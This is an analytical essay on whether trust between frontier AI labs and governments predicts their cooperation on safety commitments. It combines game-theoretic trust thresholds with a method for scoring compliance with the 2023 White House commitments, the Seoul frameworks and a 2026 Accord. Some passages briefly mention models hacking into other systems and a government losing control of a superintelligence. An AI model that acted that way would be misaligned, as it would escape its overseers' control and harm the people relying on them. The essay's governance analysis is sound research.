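# Trust between AI developers and governments as a predictor of cooperation on safety commitments

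## Trust, cooperation and why one might predict the other

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, have publicly promised to test those systems, limit what they can do, disclose their risks or delay their release. Keeping such a promise usually means giving something up. A company that spends three months on extra tests may lose customers to a competitor that skips them, and a state that holds back a military project may discover that its rival did not. Whether an actor keeps its word may therefore depend on whether it expects others to keep theirs. This is why people who argue about AI agreements often point to trust, or the lack of it, as a sign of whether the promises will be kept.

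The companies considered here are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments write rules for these labs and run institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that test models for dangerous abilities. Governments are also rivals, above all those of the United States and China. A safety commitment is a public promise by a lab or government to test, limit, disclose or delay AI work in order to reduce risk, whether or not the law requires it. A lab or government cooperates when it keeps a safety commitment even though breaking it would bring some advantage. A lab that promises not to sell a product it never meant to sell is therefore not cooperating, because it gives nothing up by keeping the promise.

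In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites the promise as a way for close competitors to avoid a harmful race. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. Heads of labs have since made a simpler offer to slow down if they could rely on their rivals to do the same.

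If the lab means what it says, its next step depends on how confident it is in its rivals and how confident it would need to be. Both are harder to determine than the lab's statement suggests, partly because "trust" covers several different things.

### What the word covers

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides the definition of trust that organisational researchers use most. It describes trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because it expects the other to do a particular thing that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. A 1998 review by Denise Rousseau and colleagues defines trust similarly, as a psychological state in which one intends to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour.

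Trust is a state of mind under both definitions, so a party can trust another without taking any risk. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, the willingness to take a risk, from behavioural trust, which is actually taking it. A lab shows behavioural trust when it gives a government institute an unreleased model, knowing that a leak would hurt the lab. A lab whose chief executive praises the institute in an interview has only stated trust. The executive may mean it, or may want a favour from the minister. Trustworthiness is the trusted party's tendency to do what others rely on it to do. Any of these can be present without the others, as when people trust swindlers or refuse to trust honest strangers.

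Mayer and colleagues also divide the reasons for thinking someone trustworthy into ability, benevolence (wishing the trusting party well, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting party accepts). They advise answering the question "Do you trust them?" with another question, "trust them to do what?" For AI commitments, the most important distinction is between motives and competence. Lab A may be certain that Lab B intends to keep its promise not to release a dangerous model, and still doubt that B's tests would reveal the danger or that B's security would keep a thief from copying the model. More reassurance about B's good faith would not remove that doubt. OpenAI's 2018 promise depends on both kinds of judgement. "Value-aligned" describes a rival's motives, while "safety-conscious" at least partly describes its habits and skill, and the clause doesn't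 name anyone outside OpenAI to judge either.

Their model describes one person trusting another inside an organisation, and they say it may not apply to other relationships. It also does not cover mutual trust. Applying it to governments and AI labs is harder still, because a government has no single state of mind and a lab may have conflicting ones.

Other definitions centre on interests. The political theorist Russell Hardin, in a 2002 passage reproduced by the research project InterPARES Trust, called trust "encapsulated interest". On this view, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. Mayer and colleagues say that I can cooperate with you without trusting you when your motives plainly lead you to do what I want anyway, because I am then hardly vulnerable. Hardin would count many of those cases as trust.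 Two researchers could therefore watch two labs keep an agreement and disagree about whether trust was involved.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust in a way that can be used in calculations. He describes it as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as the belief that it would rather exploit that cooperation, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* Because beliefs come in degrees, trust can be written as a probability. Askell and colleagues also use a probability, but theirs concerns what the other side will do, while Kydd's concerns what it wants. The two can differ a great deal because an actor that would gladly reciprocate may still defect out of fear.

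### How much trust is enough

Suppose two labs have each promised to hold back a risky model until they finish a set of tests. Each can keep the promise (cooperate) or break it (defect), and must choose before it knows what the other has done. Each lab has four possible outcomes, conventionally labelled R, T, P and S. Each letter stands for a number that measures how good that outcome is for the lab making the choice, counting everything it cares about.

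| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab cooperates** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **The lab defects** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

With these numbers, the lab does best when both hold back, because a safe market is worth more to it (4) than the profit from releasing early while its rival waits (3). But if the rival releases early, the lab would rather do so too (2) than be the only one waiting (0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects.

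Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates, as the lab sees it. If the lab cooperates, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S. If it defects, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is the better choice when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Collecting the terms gives p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S), and solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's cooperation at which the lab's own best choice is to cooperate:

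p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)), for R greater than T and P greater than S.

Here P − S is 2 and R − T is 1, so p* = 2/3. A lab that puts the chance of the other side cooperating at 70 per cent expects 2.8 from cooperating and 2.7 from defecting, so it holds back. At 60 per cent, it expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it releases.

P − S is what a lab loses by being the only one to keep its word, and R − T is what it loses by cheating a rival that kept its own. Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation. One is high trust, and the others each correspond to a cell of the table: more to gain from cooperating together (R), less to lose if the other side cheats (S), less advantage in cheating (T), and a worse result if everybody cheats (P). In this example, any one of four changes reduces the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2: raising R or S by one point, or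 lowering T or P by one point. A fine for breaking the commitment is one way to lower T.

The threshold limits how well trust predicts cooperation. In this game, a rise in trust from 60 to 70 per cent changes what a player does, but a rise from 10 to 50 or from 75 to 95 does not. Two labs can also report the same trust in each other and behave differently because they have different amounts to lose, and a forecaster who knows only the trust figures will not see why.

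Cooperation also requires both players to meet the threshold. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a version in which each player is either "normal", with the preferences in the table, or "bad", and certain to defect. The paper's cut-off for how much mistrust peace can survive is one minus the threshold above, or 1/3 with these payoffs. Suppose everyone knows that Lab A is normal, but A thinks there is a 50% chance that Lab B is bad. This exceeds the cut-off, so A will defect. If B is normal, it can work this out and will defect as well, even though it has no doubts about A's motives. B could sincerely say in a survey that it trusts A's intentions, yet it would still break the agreement.

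Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when each side's trust in the other passes the threshold, mutual cooperation becomes a stable outcome, but mutual defection remains stable too, because each side will still defect if it expects the other to. Below the threshold, only defection is stable. If the model is roughly right, very low trust should predict failure more reliably than high trust predicts success.

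Cooperation requires less trust when the labs move in turn. Suppose that Lab A acts first and Lab B can see what it did. A normal B answers restraint with restraint, because it now knows that A is not a bad type, and answers a breach with a breach. A can therefore no longer gain by breaching while B restrains. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4p, and a breach gives it a certain 2, so A needs to be only 1/2 confident that B is normal, down from 2/3. This improvement depends on B reading A's action correctly. If B has a one-in-four chance of mistaking restraint for a breach, the required confidence returns to 2/3.

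### When no amount of trust is enough

Change one number. Let T be 5, so that releasing early against a patient rival is the best outcome of all. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A lab that is completely certain of its rival compares 4 with 5 and defects. At any lower p, defecting is still ahead. (The formula for p* stops working here. With these payoffs it gives 2, which is no probability, and with others it can give a negative number, which a careless reader might take to mean that no trust is necessary.)

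If the whole AI race were a prisoner's dilemma played once, trust would not predict cooperation, because each lab would do better by defecting whatever it expected of the other. Trust can matter if the game repeats. Suppose that after each round there is a fixed chance that the two labs will face the same choice again, and that each lab either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. If the chance of another round is one half, two conditional cooperators can expect a total of 8 each, a constant defector facing a conditional cooperator gets 7, two constant defectors get 4 each, and a conditional cooperator facing a constant defector gets 2. This is an assurance game, and the level of trust above which cooperating is the better choice is again 2/3. If the chance of another round rises to four in five, that threshold drops to 2/9. If the chance is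 below one in three, defecting is better at any level of trust. Askell and colleagues make the same point without the numbers, arguing that the promise of reciprocity and the threat of retaliation can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt.

This works only if each side can tell whether the other cheated and both expect to keep dealing with each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the precision of this monitoring and how much the players value the future as the basic determinants of cooperation in such games. Askell and colleagues think that firms may compete for the lead in AI development indefinitely. But they concede that if progress became very rapid, the competition would look more like a game played once, and the incentive to cooperate would weaken. Hardin's kind of trust would weaken too, because a party encapsulates its partner's interests only if it expects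 to need that partner again.

### Is the race to superintelligence an assurance game?

So it matters a good deal whether R is larger than T. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that for states it is. They consider artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task, and accept the premises of those who want the United States to race for it. Those premises are that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know what ASI could do, and care about survival before expansion. The military advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals would match gradual progress, and an ASI that could defeat nuclear deterrence.

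Katzke and Futerman argue that, if all this is so, racing is very dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the data centres first. Losing control of a technology that can overpower any army would be disastrous, and the sudden leap that makes it decisive leaves little time to learn how to control it. Winning would also give overwhelming power to the few people who run the system, which might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Given these dangers, each state would rather nobody built ASI, and will build it only if it believes that the other will. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

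Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. The printed matrix gives the 2 to the state that held back, which would make restraint the best choice in every case and contradicts their own description, so the two figures were presumably swapped. With the figures corrected, a state would do better to hold back if it saw more than a 1 in 9 chance, about 11 per cent, that its rival would too. This is the basis of their claim that verification, checking compliance by means the checked party does not control, could be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They add that verification might mainly create some initial trust, which would then grow as each side saw the other comply.

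The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Katzke and Futerman give an example with the opposite result. In it, the United States is 90 per cent sure that it can control an ASI, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will build, since a 10 per cent risk of disaster is better than a 20 per cent one. Assuming that the American project would finish first, the payoffs are 1 for mutual restraint, 0.9 for building whatever China does, and 0 for waiting while China builds, so the threshold is 0.9. In general, the threshold equals the state's confidence that it can keep control, so a government that is 99 per cent sure it can control an ASI needs to be 99 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If that government also values being the only power with an ASI, T may exceed R. It would then be in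 a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance about its rival would persuade it to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman can reply that losing control is only one of their three dangers, since even a perfectly obedient ASI might provoke a war or end self-government at home. That reply seems right as far as it goes, but it works only if leaders believe it. One confident government is enough to prevent cooperation, as the case of Labs A and B showed. The argument also does not transfer easily to companies, which cannot bomb one another's data centres and for which being first may be very profitable. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage in being first, but acknowledge that firms which enter a market late often do better.

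### Spirals

So far p has been fixed for each side, but Askell and colleagues claim that changes in it reinforce themselves. If one company visibly comes to trust another more, it becomes more likely to cooperate, which gives the other company a reason to raise its own estimate, and so on. A visible loss of trust starts the same process in reverse. What companies reveal about their plans therefore matters, and forgiving an apparent breach can be worthwhile, because a single mistake may otherwise lead to a decline in trust that neither side wanted.

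They deduce this from the model and offer no data for it. They acknowledge that the model ignores degrees of cooperation, unintentional breaches, and agreements too vague for anyone to say who has kept them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky still give some reason to take the downward spiral seriously. In their repeated game, two normal players eventually learn to cooperate if each can see how the other has interpreted its moves. When those interpretations are private, a player does not know when its restraint has looked like aggression, so it takes the reply for an unprovoked attack and can end up in permanent conflict with an opponent who wanted peace.

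Checking up on people can also reinforce distrust. Mayer and colleagues describe older research on supervisors who monitor employees because they distrust them. The employees take the surveillance as an insult and cheat when they can, which convinces the supervisors that they were right to watch. Under strong controls, supervisors also cannot tell whether employees behave well because they are honest or because they are being watched. It is unclear whether inspectors in a data centre would have either effect on a lab or a foreign government, but the possibility makes it less certain that verification will build trust.

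### Trust first, or interests first

That hope belongs to one side of an old dispute. On the other side, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak rejects trust as a basis for agreements, according to E-International Relations. He argues that every leader represents the interests of a state, and that leaders should look for a deal that serves both sides. On this view, interests and verification produce cooperation, and trust comes afterwards, if at all. Much academic work on international institutions takes a milder version of this view, in which states that distrust one another create institutions to deal with the problem, and trust only as far as their information about each other's interests warrants.

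Rathbun (2011) disputes that account in *Before Hegemony*. He argues that some people hold a generalised trust, a belief about how trustworthy others generally are, which depends little on information about any particular partner. In his account, this trust comes before institutions and makes them easier to build. Larson, in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policy-makers misjudge an opponent's motives. Distrust can lead them to dismiss a cooperative gesture. She also observes that leaders often have domestic reasons to promote distrust of a foreign enemy, in which case what they say about the enemy is poor evidence of what they believe.

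The two positions overlap more than their advocates admit, since an interest in keeping a relationship going is what Hardin meant by trust, but they predict different things. If trust makes cooperation possible, then trust measured before an agreement should help to forecast who joins it and who keeps it, among actors with similar stakes under similar monitoring. If interests and verification explain cooperation, trust should add little to a forecast based on payoffs and inspections, and it should rise after the parties comply rather than before. A survey that finds trust and cooperation together in the same month is consistent with both positions.

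## Scoring whether a safety commitment was kept

To tell these two positions apart, a researcher needs a measure of trust taken at one time and a record of what the trusted party did afterwards. The record is hard to get because most safety commitments are loosely worded, and companies that sign them rarely publish a full account of what they did next. As a result, two honest observers can disagree about whether the same company kept its word.

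The researcher should write down what will count as keeping the commitment before measuring anybody's trust. Someone who expects trust to matter and already knows that Lab A distrusts Lab B will be tempted to count B's half-finished safety document as a breach, but to accept the same document from a lab that A likes. Defining the outcome first also lets the researcher ask about trust in a specific action. Mayer and colleagues advised asking "trust them to do what?", and the researcher can take that action from the scoring sheet. For example, an official may trust a lab in general but doubt that it will hire an auditor by 31 December, and only that doubt can be compared directly with what the lab does.

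### A procedure

Suppose a lab promises to test new models for dangerous abilities before release and share the results with the government. A scorer could assess whether the lab kept that promise as follows.

1. Split the promise into items with yes-or-no answers. Here, the lab ran the tests, it finished them before release, and it gave the results to a government body.
2. Decide what evidence will count. The scorer might accept a published test report or a statement from the government body, and refuse a remark by the chief executive in an interview.
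3. Set two dates, one by which the lab must have acted and a later one after which the scorer accepts no new evidence. Otherwise a late test can always rescue a broken promise.
4. Have two people score every item separately, noting the passage that decided each score. Count how often they agree before they discuss their differences.
5. Mark each item as kept, broken, unknown or not applicable. "Broken" requires evidence of a breach. If there is no good evidence either way, the item is unknown. If the lab released no new model, the item does not apply.

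Scoring "unknown" items separately from "broken" ones gives a range. If a lab kept k items and broke b, and u are unknown, the share it kept is between k / (k + b + u) and (k + u) / (k + b + u). A lab with six items kept, one broken and three unknown has therefore kept between 60 and 90 per cent of them. Reporting only 60 per cent would count every unknown item as broken. Dropping the unknown items would give 6 out of 7, or 86 per cent, but that assumes the lab kept unknown items at the same rate as known ones, which is doubtful when companies choose what to publish.

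### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments:

- to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming
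- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- to research risks to society
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

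The White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. They used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports, so each company could influence its score by choosing what to disclose.

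Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people who each gave a score of 1 to a random 53 per cent of the pairs would agree about half the time, so the researchers' agreement was only roughly midway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, and also to differences in how much detail the companies published.

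The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last at 13 per cent. The two scorers initially disagreed about seven indicators per company on average, so differences in their judgement could account for OpenAI's lead of one indicator over Anthropic, but not its lead of 21 over Apple.

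A zero in this study means the team found no public evidence good enough to earn a 1. The company may have broken the promise, or it may have kept it without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised to publish information under only one commitment, the one on public reporting. A missing report breaches that commitment. For the other commitments, the scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, and an outsider cannot separate the two.

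The problem is worst for model weights. The average score on that commitment was 17 per cent, or 8 of a possible 48 points across three indicators and 16 companies. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. If we treat every zero as unknown, the true rate of compliance could be anywhere from 17 to 100 per cent. Companies have a good reason to withhold details of their defences, because those details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each indicator publicly, so the others could probably say more without weakening their security. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show how well any of them protect their weights.

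Some of the high scores are misleading too. The average was highest, at 92 per cent, on the commitment about AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. That commitment has four indicators, so a company with nothing to label received 4 of the 30 possible points, as many as Apple earned in total. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84 per cent. Marking the indicators "not applicable" for the other companies would have avoided giving them these points.

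The scope of the commitments raises the same issue. In July 2023 the companies limited them to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company that never released a stronger model could argue that its promise had never taken effect. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model regardless. This is sensible for judging the industry but debatable for judging whether a particular company broke its word.

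### Why some companies scored higher

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Its six members averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

The results for Forum members and for July signatories are almost the same piece of evidence that joining such initiatives makes companies behave better, because the six Forum members are also six of the seven companies that signed in July. The seventh, Inflection, did not join the Forum and scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. One company is too few to show whether Forum membership mattered more than the signing date.

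The figures also don't show that signing or membership caused the conduct. The July signatories may have signed first because the commitments already suited them. According to the news report *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders, and the companies may already have been following most of them. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Companies that build the largest models also tend to have more people to run and write up safety tests, whatever they have signed.

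Membership in the Frontier Model Forum also raised a company's score directly, because one indicator was whether the company belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. Most of the seven companies that met this indicator did so through the Frontier Model Forum. This circularity accounts for only about 3 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and non-members.

The Forum may still have had some effect, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Testing this would require scoring companies before and after they joined and comparing the change with that at similar companies that stayed out. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after signing the White House commitments, so a researcher could run a small test using their documents from before and after that month. Wang and colleagues scored each company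 once and included only signatories, so their scores can't be used for this comparison.

### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents also promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models, as ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. These safety frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. More companies signed in the meantime, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed them by 7 February 2025.

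METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a tally of the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its count, which appears to date from soon after the Paris summit, listed eleven companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Seven had agreed to the commitments but published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

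The compliance rate for these 20 companies depends on what counts as a framework. Counting only the eleven gives 55 per cent, and accepting IBM and Samsung raises it to 65 per cent. But xAI had published only a draft, and OpenAI's document was labelled "beta", so a stricter scorer could exclude both and report 45 per cent. Each figure is defensible, and a scorer who chose among them after seeing how much the companies trusted one another could make trust look like a better or worse predictor than it is. The count is also old, so anyone judging the companies at the end of 2026 should check each of them again, because some of the seven that had not published a framework may have done so since.

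Publishing a safety framework is the easier half of the Seoul promise. A company can publish a weak one, and METR warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its contents. The promise to withhold a dangerous model takes effect only when a company finds that it cannot control the risks. Until then, the right mark for that item is "not applicable", however good the framework looks. If the company decides for itself when the risks are too high, outsiders may not be able to tell whether that point has been reached.

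### Errors that inflate the score

Counting a signed commitment as cooperation makes the prediction worthless, because the question is whether the signer will keep it. Even a careful study can give credit for joining. In the White House study, all 16 companies received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues did not treat membership as proof that companies shared information there, and they scored actual sharing with the government separately. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, by signing agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

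A scorer can also give credit for what a company would have done anyway. Every company in the study met the indicator for reporting what its models could do, and Wang and colleagues observe that the market rewards this. Such reports also advertise the product. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first safety frameworks in 2023, months before they promised to do so in Seoul. They kept that part of the promise, but this is little evidence of whether they would keep one that went against their interests. For each item, a scoring sheet therefore needs a separate note on what the company stood to gain by breaking the commitment, whether the law already required it, and whether the company was already doing it before signing.

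When a promise is vague, the scorer's own criterion decides much of the result. The companies had agreed, among other things, to work on "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They explain that they rewarded constructive steps even when a company also acted against the goal. They applied a stricter test to the equally vague promise to empower "trust and safety teams", requiring evidence that a company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Wang and colleagues doubt that such broad commitments mean much. One remedy is to report the vague items separately, so that they do not affect the score on the clear ones.

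### The White House Accord as a live case

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which some reports list as xAI. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026).

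Each company promised four layers of controls, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

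None of this had a date until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House also said that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that in December the companies would also announce "a roadmap and timeline" for their technical controls.

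The news site Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The meeting added dates, which let a scorer write a scoring sheet before anyone knows the result. The sheet below has five items for each of six companies, or 30 scores in all.

| Item | Deadline | Kept if | Broken if |
|---|---|---|---|
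| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | The company names the team's leader and describes its duties | The company or its auditor reports that no team exists |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | The company and the auditor both confirm a signed contract | The company admits that it has not hired one |
| Roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The company publishes a plan with dates | The company has published no plan, or one without dates |
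| Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | The company publishes standards in force, or its auditor confirms them | The company or its auditor reports that none are in force |
| Board committee meeting | 31 January 2027 | The company gives the date and the members, and confirms that they reviewed compliance | The company or a member reports that no such meeting took place |

An item that fits neither column is scored "unknown", or "not applicable" if the occasion for it never arose. The scorer might accept evidence until the end of February 2027 if it concerns what a company had done by the deadline. Silence counts as a breach only for the roadmap, because that is the only item the companies promised to announce. If the White House states that all six complied but gives no names or documents, the other items should remain unknown, because the administration has an interest in the Accord's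 success.

The scorer should decide in advance how to treat unclear wording. If a company promised to "aim" for a board committee meeting, and the committee tried but failed to meet in January, the company could claim that it had kept its promise. The score depends on whether the committee met, and a note should record that the company promised only to aim for a meeting. The scorer should also decide in advance whose board counts. For Google, it would be the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

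A full score in February would still be modest evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards. A company could score five out of five by appointing people, writing documents and holding a meeting, and it might have done several of these things anyway. Internal controls and outside auditors also appear in state rules and draft federal ones, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), so a company preparing for regulation would have reason to arrange both.

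The companies also write the standards they must meet. Kimberlee Weatherall, a University of Sydney law professor cited by MercoPress, objects that the Accord lets them "define what counts as safety". A company that meets very weak standards would therefore earn the same mark as one that meets strict standards. The sheet can't correct for this because it measures only whether companies kept their promises, however modest. Rating the strictness of each company's standards separately would at least keep readers from mistaking compliance for safety.

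Auditors create a similar difficulty, because nobody checks them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord does not say who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine only a few safeguards, or could have helped to design the ones it examines, and still issue a favourable report. Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably gain business from the accreditation she recommends. This is a reason for caution about her remedy, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the one-page Accord.

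A scorer can allow for this by recording who pays the auditor, whether the auditor helped to build the controls, what it was free to examine, and whether it may publish an unfavourable finding. These details will matter most after the first deadlines have passed. Desai argues that the real test comes when an auditor finds something unwelcome to the developer. If the remedy is to delay a profitable model, the company will then have something to gain by breaking its promise, so its response will be much better evidence of cooperation than its hiring of the auditor.

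## Asking labs, officials and experts whom they trust

Once a scoring sheet exists, a researcher can ask people how far they trust a lab or government to do what is on it. Most published surveys of trust in AI instead measure general trust, among people who have little say in whether labs or governments keep their promises.

### Choices to make before asking

Trust matters most among the people who decide whether to cooperate. In a lab these are the chief executive, the board and the heads of research and security, and in a government they are ministers and their senior advisers. Their estimate of what the other side will do is what a trust threshold should be compared with. More junior staff can affect the outcome too, because they see how their employer treats its promises and can resign or speak out. Outside experts advise both sides and may answer more freely. The public has the least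 direct influence, though angry voters can make breaking a promise riskier.

Surveying one group is a poor way to learn whom another group trusts. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that machine-learning researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average trust rating of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave it 1.56.

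The researcher must then decide what respondents are being asked to trust. YouGov's poll question *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (November 2026) names no company, action or date, all of which a question about a safety commitment needs.

The usual answer scale runs from "no trust at all" to "a great deal of trust". Two lab directors may both choose "a fair amount" even though one means a 60 per cent chance that a rival will comply and the other means 75 per cent. If both have a trust threshold of two-thirds, only the second will cooperate. Asking for a percentage avoids this ambiguity. The form should also offer a separate "don't know" option, because some people type 50 when they have no idea.

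Anonymity matters most for lab staff, who may have a lot to lose by being frank. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even staff who want to be heard often hide their names. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by employees of frontier labs, 267 of them (nearly a quarter) anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted online by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to the Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives*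 (2026). A researcher who relied on interviews with named employees would probably have missed how common that view was.

The researcher should collect the answers before the deadline and before any news that reveals the result. People who already know that a lab broke its promise will tend to remember having doubted it. The researcher should also ask again after the deadline to see whether trust rose only once the lab had complied.

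### Surveys from before 2025

Three of the most relevant surveys are now dated. Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. The researchers asked each person to imagine that five organisations, picked at random from a longer list, were in a position to shape advanced AI, and to say how much they trusted each one to do so "in the best interests of the public".

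Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN scored above 2 out of 3. The European Union averaged 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft did relatively well among companies, and Facebook did worst of the American companies. Governments and militaries received low ratings.

The answers also varied with where respondents had earned their first degree. Researchers with a first degree from the United States gave Western technology companies an average trust rating of 1.29 and Chinese ones 0.46. Those with a first degree from China gave 1.56 and 1.16. Both groups trusted the Western companies more, but the gap was about half as large in the second group. A survey of AI researchers could therefore find more or less trust in Chinese companies depending only on the mix of respondents.

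These results do not show how much researchers trust these companies now. The researchers answered in 2019, before Anthropic existed and before OpenAI had a mass-market product. Timing also complicates the comparison between researchers and the public, because the public survey took place in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit, and the researchers answered after OpenAI had announced a for-profit arm in March 2019.

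The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). Almost all of the 51 who answered agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits of their models.

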